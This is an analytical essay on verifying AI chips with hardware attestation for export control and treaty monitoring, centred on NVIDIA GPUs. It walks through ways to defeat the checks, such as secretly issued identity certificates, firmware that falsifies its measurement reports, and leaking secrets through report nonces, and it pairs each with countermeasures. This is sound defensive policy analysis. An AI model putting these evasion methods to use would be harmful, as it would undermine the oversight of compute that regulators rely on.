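*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems inside protected hardware, accepts a similar dependence on AMD and Intel. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of those companies' firmware, so users have to trust the vendor. The paper treats this as less of a risk because these layers are identical for every user, so a cloud operator can't use them to target one victim. That is less reassuring for an export authority, which is worried about the chipmaker as well as the operator. Still, a chipmaker that cheated in its boot code would be cheating every customer, including cloud companies with large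 security teams.

The GPU will run the later firmware only if it carries NVIDIA's signature, so a thief with the signing key could make altered firmware that any suitable GPU would accept. The regulator would notice an ordinary alteration because the firmware's hash would not match any that NVIDIA had published. Firmware designed to falsify the report is much more dangerous because it could hide that mismatch.

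### What a matching hash means

A reference value links a number to a firmware version. It says nothing about what the firmware does, and its label can mislead.

When the programmer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* modified the driver, the "driver" values still matched. The match was correct because these values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but it could not reveal the change to the driver itself. The programmer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU. The reply listed what the GPU measures but gave no method for doing this.

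If NVIDIA explained how to calculate each reference value from the files it releases, the authority could do the calculation itself and question any value that had no file behind it. This would help the authority catch false values that customer complaints would not reveal. If NVIDIA attached the wrong hash to a version by mistake, lawful chips would start failing and customers would complain. But a manifest can list several acceptable values for one record, and a false extra value would let one more piece of firmware pass without causing any chip to fail.

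Without NVIDIA's help, the authority can still learn something about what the records measure by installing a series of driver and VBIOS versions on its own GPU and noting which of the 64 records change. If record 9 changed with every new driver but never with a new VBIOS, it would probably measure something that the driver loads. This might take an engineer a week.

### Revocation, publication and government pressure

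Suppose NVIDIA learns in March that someone copied a provisioner's private key at one factory. Revoking the provisioner's certificate would make every chip certified under it fail verification, perhaps 50,000 chips, nearly all with honest owners. That would anger customers and bring bad press, so NVIDIA might well investigate for a month first. During that month, the authority would find nothing new on the revocation lists it downloads, so it could not tell from them that the key had been copied.

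A rule should therefore require NVIDIA to report a suspected theft privately to the authority within a day, before NVIDIA decides whether to revoke anything. The authority can refuse a certificate without NVIDIA's permission, but it could inspect the suspect chips first to spare honest owners a public failure.

The regulator could easily tell if the manufacturer stopped publishing reference values, but would struggle to replace them. Its archived files would still let it appraise chips on existing firmware, but chips running newer versions would come back as undetermined. If operators updated twice a year, most of the fleet would be in that state within six months. The regulator could let operators keep old versions for longer, although this would leave known flaws in place. Depositing the files with a third party would preserve existing reference values if the manufacturer went bankrupt,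 but would not provide values for future firmware.

A government could also order a chipmaker to certify a software program as a genuine chip, sign special firmware or withhold a revocation, and forbid it to tell anyone. Such an order from the US government is less of a risk for BIS than for a foreign authority.

### If someone issues certificates in secret

Suppose a factory employee issues 100 extra device identity certificates for keys stored in ordinary software. An operator licensed for 1,000 GPUs sends 100 of them to a forbidden buyer as soon as they arrive, then registers the 100 false identities in their place.

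When the authority challenges one of these identities, the program does the following:

1. It signs an attestation certificate for itself, which it can do because it has a certified identity key.
2. It fills in the approved measurements, copied from NVIDIA's published manifests.
3. It adds the nonce, signs the report and returns it with the certificates.

The false chip passes all nine steps and a timed location check. Its certificate chain leads to the authority's own copy of the root, and nobody has revoked anything. The signature, nonce and firmware identities are correct, the measurements match, and the chip's identity is on the register. The 100 real GPUs need no certificates, because a chip can train a model without attesting to anyone.

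The weak point in this scheme is registration, because a secret certificate can't fool the authority unless it is on the register. Officials can keep false identities off the register by reading identities from powered-on chips at the exporter's warehouse, before the operator has touched them. But if the authority copies its register from a list supplied by the manufacturer, whoever issued the secret certificates might be able to add them to that list too.

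Warranty replacements also create an opportunity to cheat, because they introduce new chip identities after delivery. The authority should register each replacement before it ships. It should also count each site's replacements and visit a site that reports 100 in a year instead of the usual four or five.

An inspector who picked 29 of the 1,000 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the false ones. The operator would then have to produce a GPU that gives the chosen chip's identity while the server is disconnected from all networks. The inspector can also set a calculation that only a real H100 could finish in time, in case somebody has hidden the program in the server.

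### If NVIDIA-signed firmware reports falsely

NVIDIA, or a thief with its signing key, could make a special version of the GPU's start-up firmware for one customer. This firmware could fill its reports with approved hashes regardless of what the chip is running. It could also give the chip's attestation key to the host, so that a program could keep answering attestation requests after the chip has been removed.

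The certificate chain, signature and nonce are all valid because the chip is genuine. The measurement records match because the special firmware wrote them to match. The special firmware also passes step 6 by reporting its own identity, which matches the one in the certificate. It would fail if it claimed to be the ordinary version, because the certificate reflects what the boot code measured.

The authority therefore also needs to compare each chip's firmware identity with those of other chips that report the same driver and VBIOS. If 99,900 chips share one identity and 100 chips at a single site have another, an engineer should ask NVIDIA why. The comparison takes almost no extra work because the identities are already in the archive.

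The verification would fail if the boot code reported false information, or if the special firmware could have a false certificate signed with the device identity key. NVIDIA's assurance that firmware never reads this key doesn't fully rule out the second failure, because firmware that could request signatures without reading the key would do just as much damage.

A more careful manufacturer would put the false reporting into the firmware version that everyone receives, along with a hidden command to switch it on. All the chips would then have the same firmware identity and the published hashes, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. Someone would have to find the command in the code or catch a chip doing something other than what it had reported. This approach would also be much riskier for the manufacturer, because the backdoor would be in every customer's machines, where any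 customer might discover it or a criminal might use it.

### Public logs of certificates and firmware

*SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, recounts how hackers used the signing key of DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, to create hundreds of rogue ones. Most browsers stopped accepting the company's certificates. Engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response to incidents like this one. It puts certificates in transparency logs, where others can find rogue ones, but it doesn't stop anyone from issuing them.

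The logs are most effective when browsers refuse certificates that aren't in them. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains that a rogue certificate then has to appear in public before an attacker can use it. An export authority could likewise reject any device identity certificate that the manufacturer hasn't logged. The manufacturer would then have to log the 100 secret certificates for the authority to accept them.

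Rogue certificates can be hard to recognise in the log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) points out that deciding whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the customer knows. A website's owner knows which certificates they requested, but nobody outside the factory knows which chips should exist, so an auditor has to compare the number of certificates with the number of chips. If the log holds 1,003,000 certificates for a GPU model, and the manufacturer can account for 1,000,000 chips sold, in stock or scrapped, it has to explain the other 3,000 certificates. The manufacturer could still attribute a batch of 100 rogue certificates to chips scrapped after certification, unless it has to record each scrapped chip by its certificate.

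The same paper describes a log operator that signs a promise to include a certificate but never includes it. The authority's verifier should therefore require proof that the certificate is actually in the log. For chips already sold, the manufacturer would need a deadline for logging old certificates, and a dishonest manufacturer could log false ones before that deadline.

Logging reference values and signed firmware should work better, because there are far fewer of them and each should correspond to a release that other people can download. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a design for processing data from people's devices on protected servers, publishes signed endorsements of its programs to a log run by an independent non-profit, and lets a client accept only programs that an independent auditor has vetted. An authority could similarly accept a reference value only when both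 NVIDIA and an outside reviewer have signed it. It could also refuse any firmware identity that isn't in the log, which would block the special version made for one customer.

### Source review and reproducible builds

The outside reviewer needs to know that the source code they read is the code in the chip. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so the reviewer can build the firmware and compare its hash with the reference value. Without reproducible builds, a matching hash shows which file is on the chip, but not whether that file was built from the source the reviewer read.

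Few developers make their builds reproducible, even where attestation is the main selling point. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of software that runs in protected hardware environments. Of these, 88 lacked either source code or a reference to compare a build with. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27 without help, but could reproduce the measurement for only ten, and for three of those they needed information that wasn't public. In all, they could not reproduce 91% of the deployments. Many of the technical causes were trivial, such as a file recording its own creation time. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed described reproducibility as a priority.

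These were applications, not chip firmware, and a large chipmaker may have tidier build systems. But chipmakers are unlikely to offer reproducible builds unless a rule or a big customer requires them.

NVIDIA would probably refuse to publish the source code of its security firmware. It could instead let the authority's reviewers read and compile the code on NVIDIA's premises. The reviewers couldn't reproduce NVIDIA's signature without the signing key, but they could compare the rest of the firmware file with their own compiled version.

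The Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, launched an industry scheme for such reviews, called S.A.F.E., in 2023. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), the vendor gives the reviewers its design documents and access to its experts. The narrowest review looks for vulnerabilities in single components, a wider one adds the interactions between components, and the widest adds resistance to physical attack.

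The scheme has no pass or fail, and nothing is published unless the vendor asks, although reviewers can refuse to issue a report if the vendor has withheld too much. That suits a company that wants advice, but an export authority should require the widest review and a follow-up review for every new firmware version, and it should receive the full report directly.

AI chips have started to go through the scheme. According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short audit report, for its MI300X GPUs. A review can find many vulnerabilities. NCC Group, the security company where Kondziela and colleagues work, found 26 in Caliptra, an open-source design for the security core of a chip, and the developers dealt with them before the report came out.

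Those were presumably honest mistakes. A backdoor disguised as one would be harder to recognise, and a reproducible build wouldn't help with that. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about Apple's cloud service for AI. Apple publishes the programs that its servers measure, but not in a form that outsiders can rebuild from source. Even with a perfect rebuild, someone would still have to work out what the programs do with people's data. Apple may also publish some programs up to 90 days late. If an export authority accepted such a delay, its verdicts could be undetermined for up to 90 days after an update.

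### Examining chips in a laboratory

Source review can't show that the boot code in the silicon is the code the reviewers read. A laboratory could check this by taking a chip apart and comparing its circuits with the design files. Researchers have tried this on older chips, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that they missed some of the changes on the smallest chips.

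In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images using a better comparison method, which missed none of the changes. But in all four manufacturing processes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, they also found pairs of circuit elements that look identical in the images even though they do different jobs. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and the H100's circuits are much finer than that.

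The study also assumes that the finished design contains nothing malicious and that any tampering happens at the foundry or on the way there. An export authority worried about NVIDIA itself can't assume this, because a chip with a backdoor in its official design would still match its design files.

The examination also normally destroys the chip, so the regulator can examine only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that if a foundry alters only part of a batch, destroying a few chips can't show that the rest are unaltered. If 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including one.

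Most authorities would do better to buy chips at random and test them switched on. An authority can then confirm that each chip has a logged certificate and that its measurements change when the firmware does. These tests would catch careless boot code, but probably not boot code that waits for a secret command. The authority should include some chips from licensed sites, in case altered chips go only to certain customers.

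### Legal penalties

A digital signature is useful evidence against the company that made it, because it shows that the statement came from the company's key. If NVIDIA signed a false reference value, it would have to claim that someone had stolen the key or that the value was an error. A named executive could be required to certify each year that the factories issued no unlogged certificates, which would give that person a strong reason to ask questions. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help, because it takes several people to carry out a secret order to a factory.

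Fines have to be larger when discovery is less likely. If a secret arrangement earned $100 million and had a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make the arrangement unprofitable on average. Deliberate fraud is also hard to prove, so smaller, automatic penalties would be sensible for violations that are easy to establish, such as a late revocation notice or a missing log entry.

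The threat to reject all of the manufacturer's certificates is less credible than it was against DigiNotar, whose customers could buy certificates from another company. If an export authority rejected NVIDIA's root certificate, it could no longer verify any licensed NVIDIA chip. It could more easily stop licensing new exports of the affected model until NVIDIA corrected the problem. No penalty would help if a government had compelled the company to lie.

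### An identity check without the manufacturer's certificates

It would be safer if the chip's identity didn't depend entirely on a key that NVIDIA installed. Researchers have extracted device keys from some secure hardware, so even an honest manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will extract a chip's key.

The regulator could issue its own certificates. Birkholz and colleagues describe owners who act as endorsers for their own devices, and a draft specification from the Open Compute Project sets out how a party could choose one of a device's key pairs, establish trust in it and install a certificate for it. The draft still has gaps, and NVIDIA's products would have to support this process. NVIDIA doesn't allow anyone else's certificates on the separate security chips in its switch trays. A new certificate also wouldn't help if the new key came from a fused secret that somebody had already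 copied.

The authority could also recognise a chip by its physical quirks. No two GPUs are exactly alike, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) turns the differences into a fingerprint. A program makes the GPU's many processing units compete to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so varies from chip to chip. A number called a seed sets which threads compete and how long each waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. The authority would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip was sold, then send an unused seed for each check so that an operator couldn't replay an old answer.

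Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

That is promising for a first test, but 24 chips is a small sample. An authority checking 1,000 chips a day, running the test once on each, might get about 12 wrong answers even if accuracy held up, and accuracy may well fall as the number of chips grows. Tee and Happel haven't yet shown whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip quickly enough to pass. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker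 who has defeated the known ones can't be sure what the next challenge will be.

Registration would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours if the regulator used a fresh seed every day for five years, since each of the 1,825 seeds would need eight runs of 2.9 seconds. For weekly checks, it would take less than two hours. The regulator would have to record the fingerprints itself or watch them being recorded, because fingerprints supplied by the manufacturer would bring back the dependence they were meant to remove.

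The method isn't yet suitable for measuring distance either, although Tee and Happel intend it for that. If the 2.9-second run varied by 1%, the distance would be uncertain by about 2,900 km. An operator who overclocked the chip might gain a similar margin.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* takes a related approach, identifying a consumer GPU from its memory timing without a vendor key. Neither method reveals what firmware a chip is running, so neither would expose firmware that reports falsely. They would be most useful against secret certificates and copied keys, because a program with a valid key still can't easily imitate the races inside a particular GPU. For now, an authority could record fingerprints for a few hundred chips as a trial and treat a mismatch as a reason to inspect, while still basing its verdict on the certificate.

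## Running the verifier under a treaty

An international body could use the same verifier to monitor an agreement between governments. Suppose the United States, China and ten other countries agree to limit the largest AI training runs and to declare every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The body would need NVIDIA's certificates and reference values for chips in all twelve countries, but it would have no power over NVIDIA.

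An export authority can refuse to license a manufacturer's shipments, but a treaty binds governments, so the treaty body could only ask the US government to make NVIDIA comply. The US government is also one of the parties the body is checking.

| | Export authority | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make the manufacturer publish | The authority | The manufacturer's home state |
| Who is being checked | Foreign buyers | Governments, including the home state |
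| Who has to accept a verdict | The authority and its courts | Every party |
| Who might cheat | Smugglers and corrupt officials | Governments with their own chipmakers and spies |

The manufacturer's home state also has the easiest way to cheat. The US government could order NVIDIA to leave 20,000 GPUs out of its production records and deliver them to a secret site. China could do the same with chips from Huawei.

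### China's questions about the H20

The host state, meaning the country where the chips are, also worries that its chips might do more than report on themselves. China raised this concern publicly in 2025 about the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with American export rules.

On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit supporting material. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that NVIDIA had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips.

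NVIDIA denied that its chips have any backdoors that would let someone control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that such features would help hackers. Reber's background is unlikely to have reassured Beijing, since he is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

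By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been the only motive, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that a year later China was admitting NVIDIA's H200s only case by case while domestic chips took over the market.

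NVIDIA's denial was a company's statement about hardware that outsiders can't fully inspect. An endorsement is a signed statement of the same kind, so it can't reassure a government that doubts the signer. NVIDIA's post lists "independent validation" among the requirements for secure products, and a host state would want to choose the validator.

Congress has since given China more reason to worry about tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. This doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden function, and the June text of the Act doesn't order kill switches. But Chinese officials could reasonably worry that next year's firmware will do things that this year's doesn't.

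### Publication duties in national law

The treaty has to oblige each government to regulate its own chipmakers. The Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way, requiring each member to pass national laws that apply its bans to people and companies. An AI treaty could turn the publication duties for an export authority into articles like these:

1. *National law.* Each party shall require its chipmakers to publish their certificates, reference values and revocation notices, with an explanation of every measurement. The law shall be in force before the party's first inspection.
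2. *Equal access.* Manufacturers shall send identical files to the treaty body and every party at the same time, without fees or individual agreements.
3. *No false endorsements.* No party shall order a manufacturer to certify a false identity, publish a false reference value or conceal a stolen key.
4. *Sanctions.* No party's sanctions or export controls shall restrict these files.
5. *Responsibility.* If a manufacturer stops publishing, its home state is in breach. The countries that bought its chips are not.

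The third article would be hard to enforce, because a government that gave such an order would keep it secret. Public logs with witnesses in rival countries would at least make it harder to send one country a different file than the others receive.

National law may also not apply to the factory. NVIDIA is American, but the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan would struggle to join a treaty that included China. The American law would have to make NVIDIA write the factory duties into its contracts with suppliers, including a duty to admit the treaty body's inspectors.

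### Sanctions, updates and revocation

Governments sometimes restrict support for equipment that a customer already owns. Faisal reports that the MATCH Act, another bill going into the defence package, would require companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. A similar rule for GPUs could stop NVIDIA from sending reference values to a Chinese data centre or to a treaty body with Chinese staff.

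As operators updated their firmware, the verifier would then return "undetermined" for more and more chips in China. The government that imposed the sanctions could cite those verdicts as signs of evasion. It would lose little by exempting reference values, because a hash gives nobody extra computing power. Each party should also hold a full copy of the archive, so that no single country can cut off access to the old files.

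Security updates are harder to exempt from sanctions, since they improve the chips. If sanctions block an update, the operator can't meet a 30-day deadline for installing it. The treaty body should suspend the deadline and inspect the site instead of failing the chips.

A home state could also misuse revocation. If it ordered NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of every GPU in a rival country, the chips would keep working but could no longer prove their identity. The treaty should require a stated reason for each revocation, and the body should treat any mass revocation as undetermined until it has investigated.

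### Letting every party reproduce a verdict

An export authority can keep its appraisal policy secret and let a court-appointed expert rerun a disputed case. Under a treaty, governments would accept verdicts about each other, so each would need the policy, the software, the manufacturers' files and access to the evidence.

Openness about how the verifier works also helps cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests publishing some details of a verification system for outside testing and keeping others confidential. For this verifier, the rules for judging a report can be public, because knowing them doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The regulator should keep secret which chips it will challenge, and when, until it sends the challenge.

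Suppose China's copy of the verifier fails 40 American chips that the treaty body's copy passed. The two sides should first compare the hashes of their inputs, since one may have used an older revocation list. If the inputs are identical, the software must differ, and the verdicts should count as undetermined until engineers from both sides find the fault. The treaty should set a deadline for this, or a party could block verdicts indefinitely by inventing disagreements.

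Governments may also suspect the body's own staff. A corrupt official could choose the nonces in advance and leak them to a host, which could collect the signed reports before moving its chips. To prevent this, each party can contribute a random number to every challenge, and the body can hash the numbers into the 32-byte nonce. Nobody can predict the result as long as at least one party keeps its number secret until the challenge.

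Rivals could instead check each other directly. Baker and colleagues expect a state to trust a third party more than a rival not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it would lack the intelligence services of a major state. They suggest compromises, such as a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

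### What the evidence reveals to other countries

Attestation reports don't contain models or training data, but they could still be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

| Part of the evidence | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Device identity certificates | How many chips a site has, and when they move |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which chips have known, unpatched flaws |
| Measurement records | Unusual settings, or a recent reboot, as with chip 417 |
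| Time taken to reply | Roughly how far away the chip could be |
| Random data and signature from the chip | Anything that malicious firmware hides there |

The H100's unexplained measurement records are a problem, because a host can't approve the release of a number whose meaning it doesn't know.

The random data is harder to deal with. In SPDM, the format of NVIDIA's reports, the chip adds a 32-byte random number. Malicious firmware could replace this number with encrypted secrets, which would look just as random, and the host couldn't remove them without invalidating the signature. If 10,000 chips each sent one report a day, they could leak 320 kilobytes daily, or about 117 megabytes a year. That is far too little to leak a frontier model, which can be terabytes in size, but one report could carry an encryption key that protects the model.

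The host could avoid most of this risk by keeping the evidence in the country. Baker and colleagues describe computer clusters that both sides secure. The verifying side supplies and protects the machines, while the host controls everything that leaves the building. An attestation verifier would need only one or two ordinary computers. The verifying side could bring twenty, let the host pick some at random to take apart, and use the others. The only daily output might be a count such as "997 pass, 0 fail, 3 undetermined".

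However, officials from other governments would then have to travel to the site to rerun the appraisal under the host's supervision, and the host would have to preserve the evidence for them. The body could publish a hash of each day's evidence so that the host couldn't later replace the evidence unnoticed.

The treaty also has to override any national law that blocks the agreed output. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports that the H20 summons was based on laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Without an explicit exception, a host could cite laws like these to block any check it found inconvenient.

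### How ready the chips are

Baker and colleagues wrote a working paper for the research organisation RAND, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers six ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The study proposes checking more than a chip's identity and firmware. The chip would also sign certificates showing which code and data had produced a model. These certificates could reveal more about the chip's work than any outside sensor, but according to the study, current chips and the next generation are probably not secure enough. A graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing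 and secure start-up technologies. The study also criticises NVIDIA for not offering bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws, and for not giving security a separate region of the GPU.

Much of this record concerns other companies' processors, and a high count of flaws can also mean that people searched hard. Still, manufacturers can't repair a flaw in the silicon with an update. The study estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It does not rule out that existing features are secure enough, and identity checks need less security from those features than certificates for whole training runs would.

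Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and reaches a similar view. Attestation built on today's commercial systems is a near-term prospect, but a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips needs more research. Ansari groups attestation with bilateral enforcement and leaves it out of the core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty, which include physical inspections and meters inside the chips that count calculations. The least mature mechanisms could take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy.

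These ratings may not apply to signed reports alone, because Ansari's entry for remote attestation also includes licences that a chip must keep renewing to run at full speed. Such licences are much closer than signed reports to the kill switch China feared, and a treaty could use the reports without the licences.

Ansari also argues that the hardware should show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, but doesn't have to be impossible to break. A state might extract the key from one chip in a specialised laboratory, but doing so for thousands would be economically implausible. The more serious threat is a backdoor added to a whole production run.

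### Confidential computing on several GPUs

Confidential computing now works across several GPUs in one server. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published tests on eight Blackwell B200s with the traffic between GPUs encrypted. Encrypting that traffic accounted for the entire 10–13% loss in training performance. Ansari's April 2026 objection that confidential computing doesn't yet support multi-GPU work is therefore out of date. It relied on an earlier paper that expected NVIDIA to add this support in its next generation.

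An operator could therefore keep an eight-GPU server in confidential-computing mode, which attestation requires, instead of interrupting work for each check. But the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. If the mode slowed training by the same proportion in a 10,000-GPU cluster, the operator would lose the output of 1,000 to 1,300 GPUs, and a government might refuse to accept that. Asad and Grunseid also assumed that the system was secure, and both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai.

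### Can a treaty rest on one country's companies?

Critics could argue that a treaty shouldn't rely on attestation because attestation depends too heavily on American companies. The US government could compel NVIDIA to endorse something false, and China has already shown that it doesn't accept NVIDIA's assurances. Adding Chinese chips would make the arrangement more equal but not more trustworthy, because the US government would then have to rely on Huawei's certificates. American leverage over chipmaking may also not last. In Ansari's pessimistic estimate, it erodes by about 2032, roughly when the slowest mechanisms would be ready.

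Attestation can be one layer of verification among several. Baker and colleagues want each layer to work largely on its own, so that anyone cheating has to defeat them all. For example, a government that wanted a backdoor in a chip would need help from inside the manufacturer. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people there would normally know about a change to an existing design, and any of them might talk. Countries with weak intelligence services could also rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

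How much inspections add to attestation depends on whether the two fail independently. If attestation missed 30% of violations and inspections independently missed 40%, the two together would miss only 12%. But if inspectors identified chips only by NVIDIA's certificates, one batch of false certificates could defeat both. Inspectors therefore also need tests that don't rely on the manufacturer, such as opening servers and having the chips run timed calculations.

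Attestation can support a treaty if the treaty never treats a pass as proof of compliance. A failed or missing report is an easily obtained and useful reason to send inspectors. A pass can lower a site's priority for inspection, but the treaty body should still visit some passing sites at random. Attestation can't replace inspections if the parties won't accept them.

### Undeclared chips

Attestation does not reveal undeclared chips, so a country could pass every check at its declared sites while training a forbidden model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task with its own methods.

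Procurement records can help. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth over $3 billion tied to restricted NVIDIA chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The total includes planned purchases and finished installations. The article wrongly reports that Jensen Huang had stepped down as NVIDIA's chief executive, so its account of the figures needs checking against the Reuters report.

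Satellite images and suppliers' records can point inspectors to suspicious buildings, though a government could hide a data centre underground or split the work among many small sites. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could still expose such a project, because building it would take many people. They also propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction.

Chips sold before the treaty are the hardest to trace. The study cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. If the parties accounted for 99% of them, about 40,000 would still be missing, even if every declared chip passed verification.
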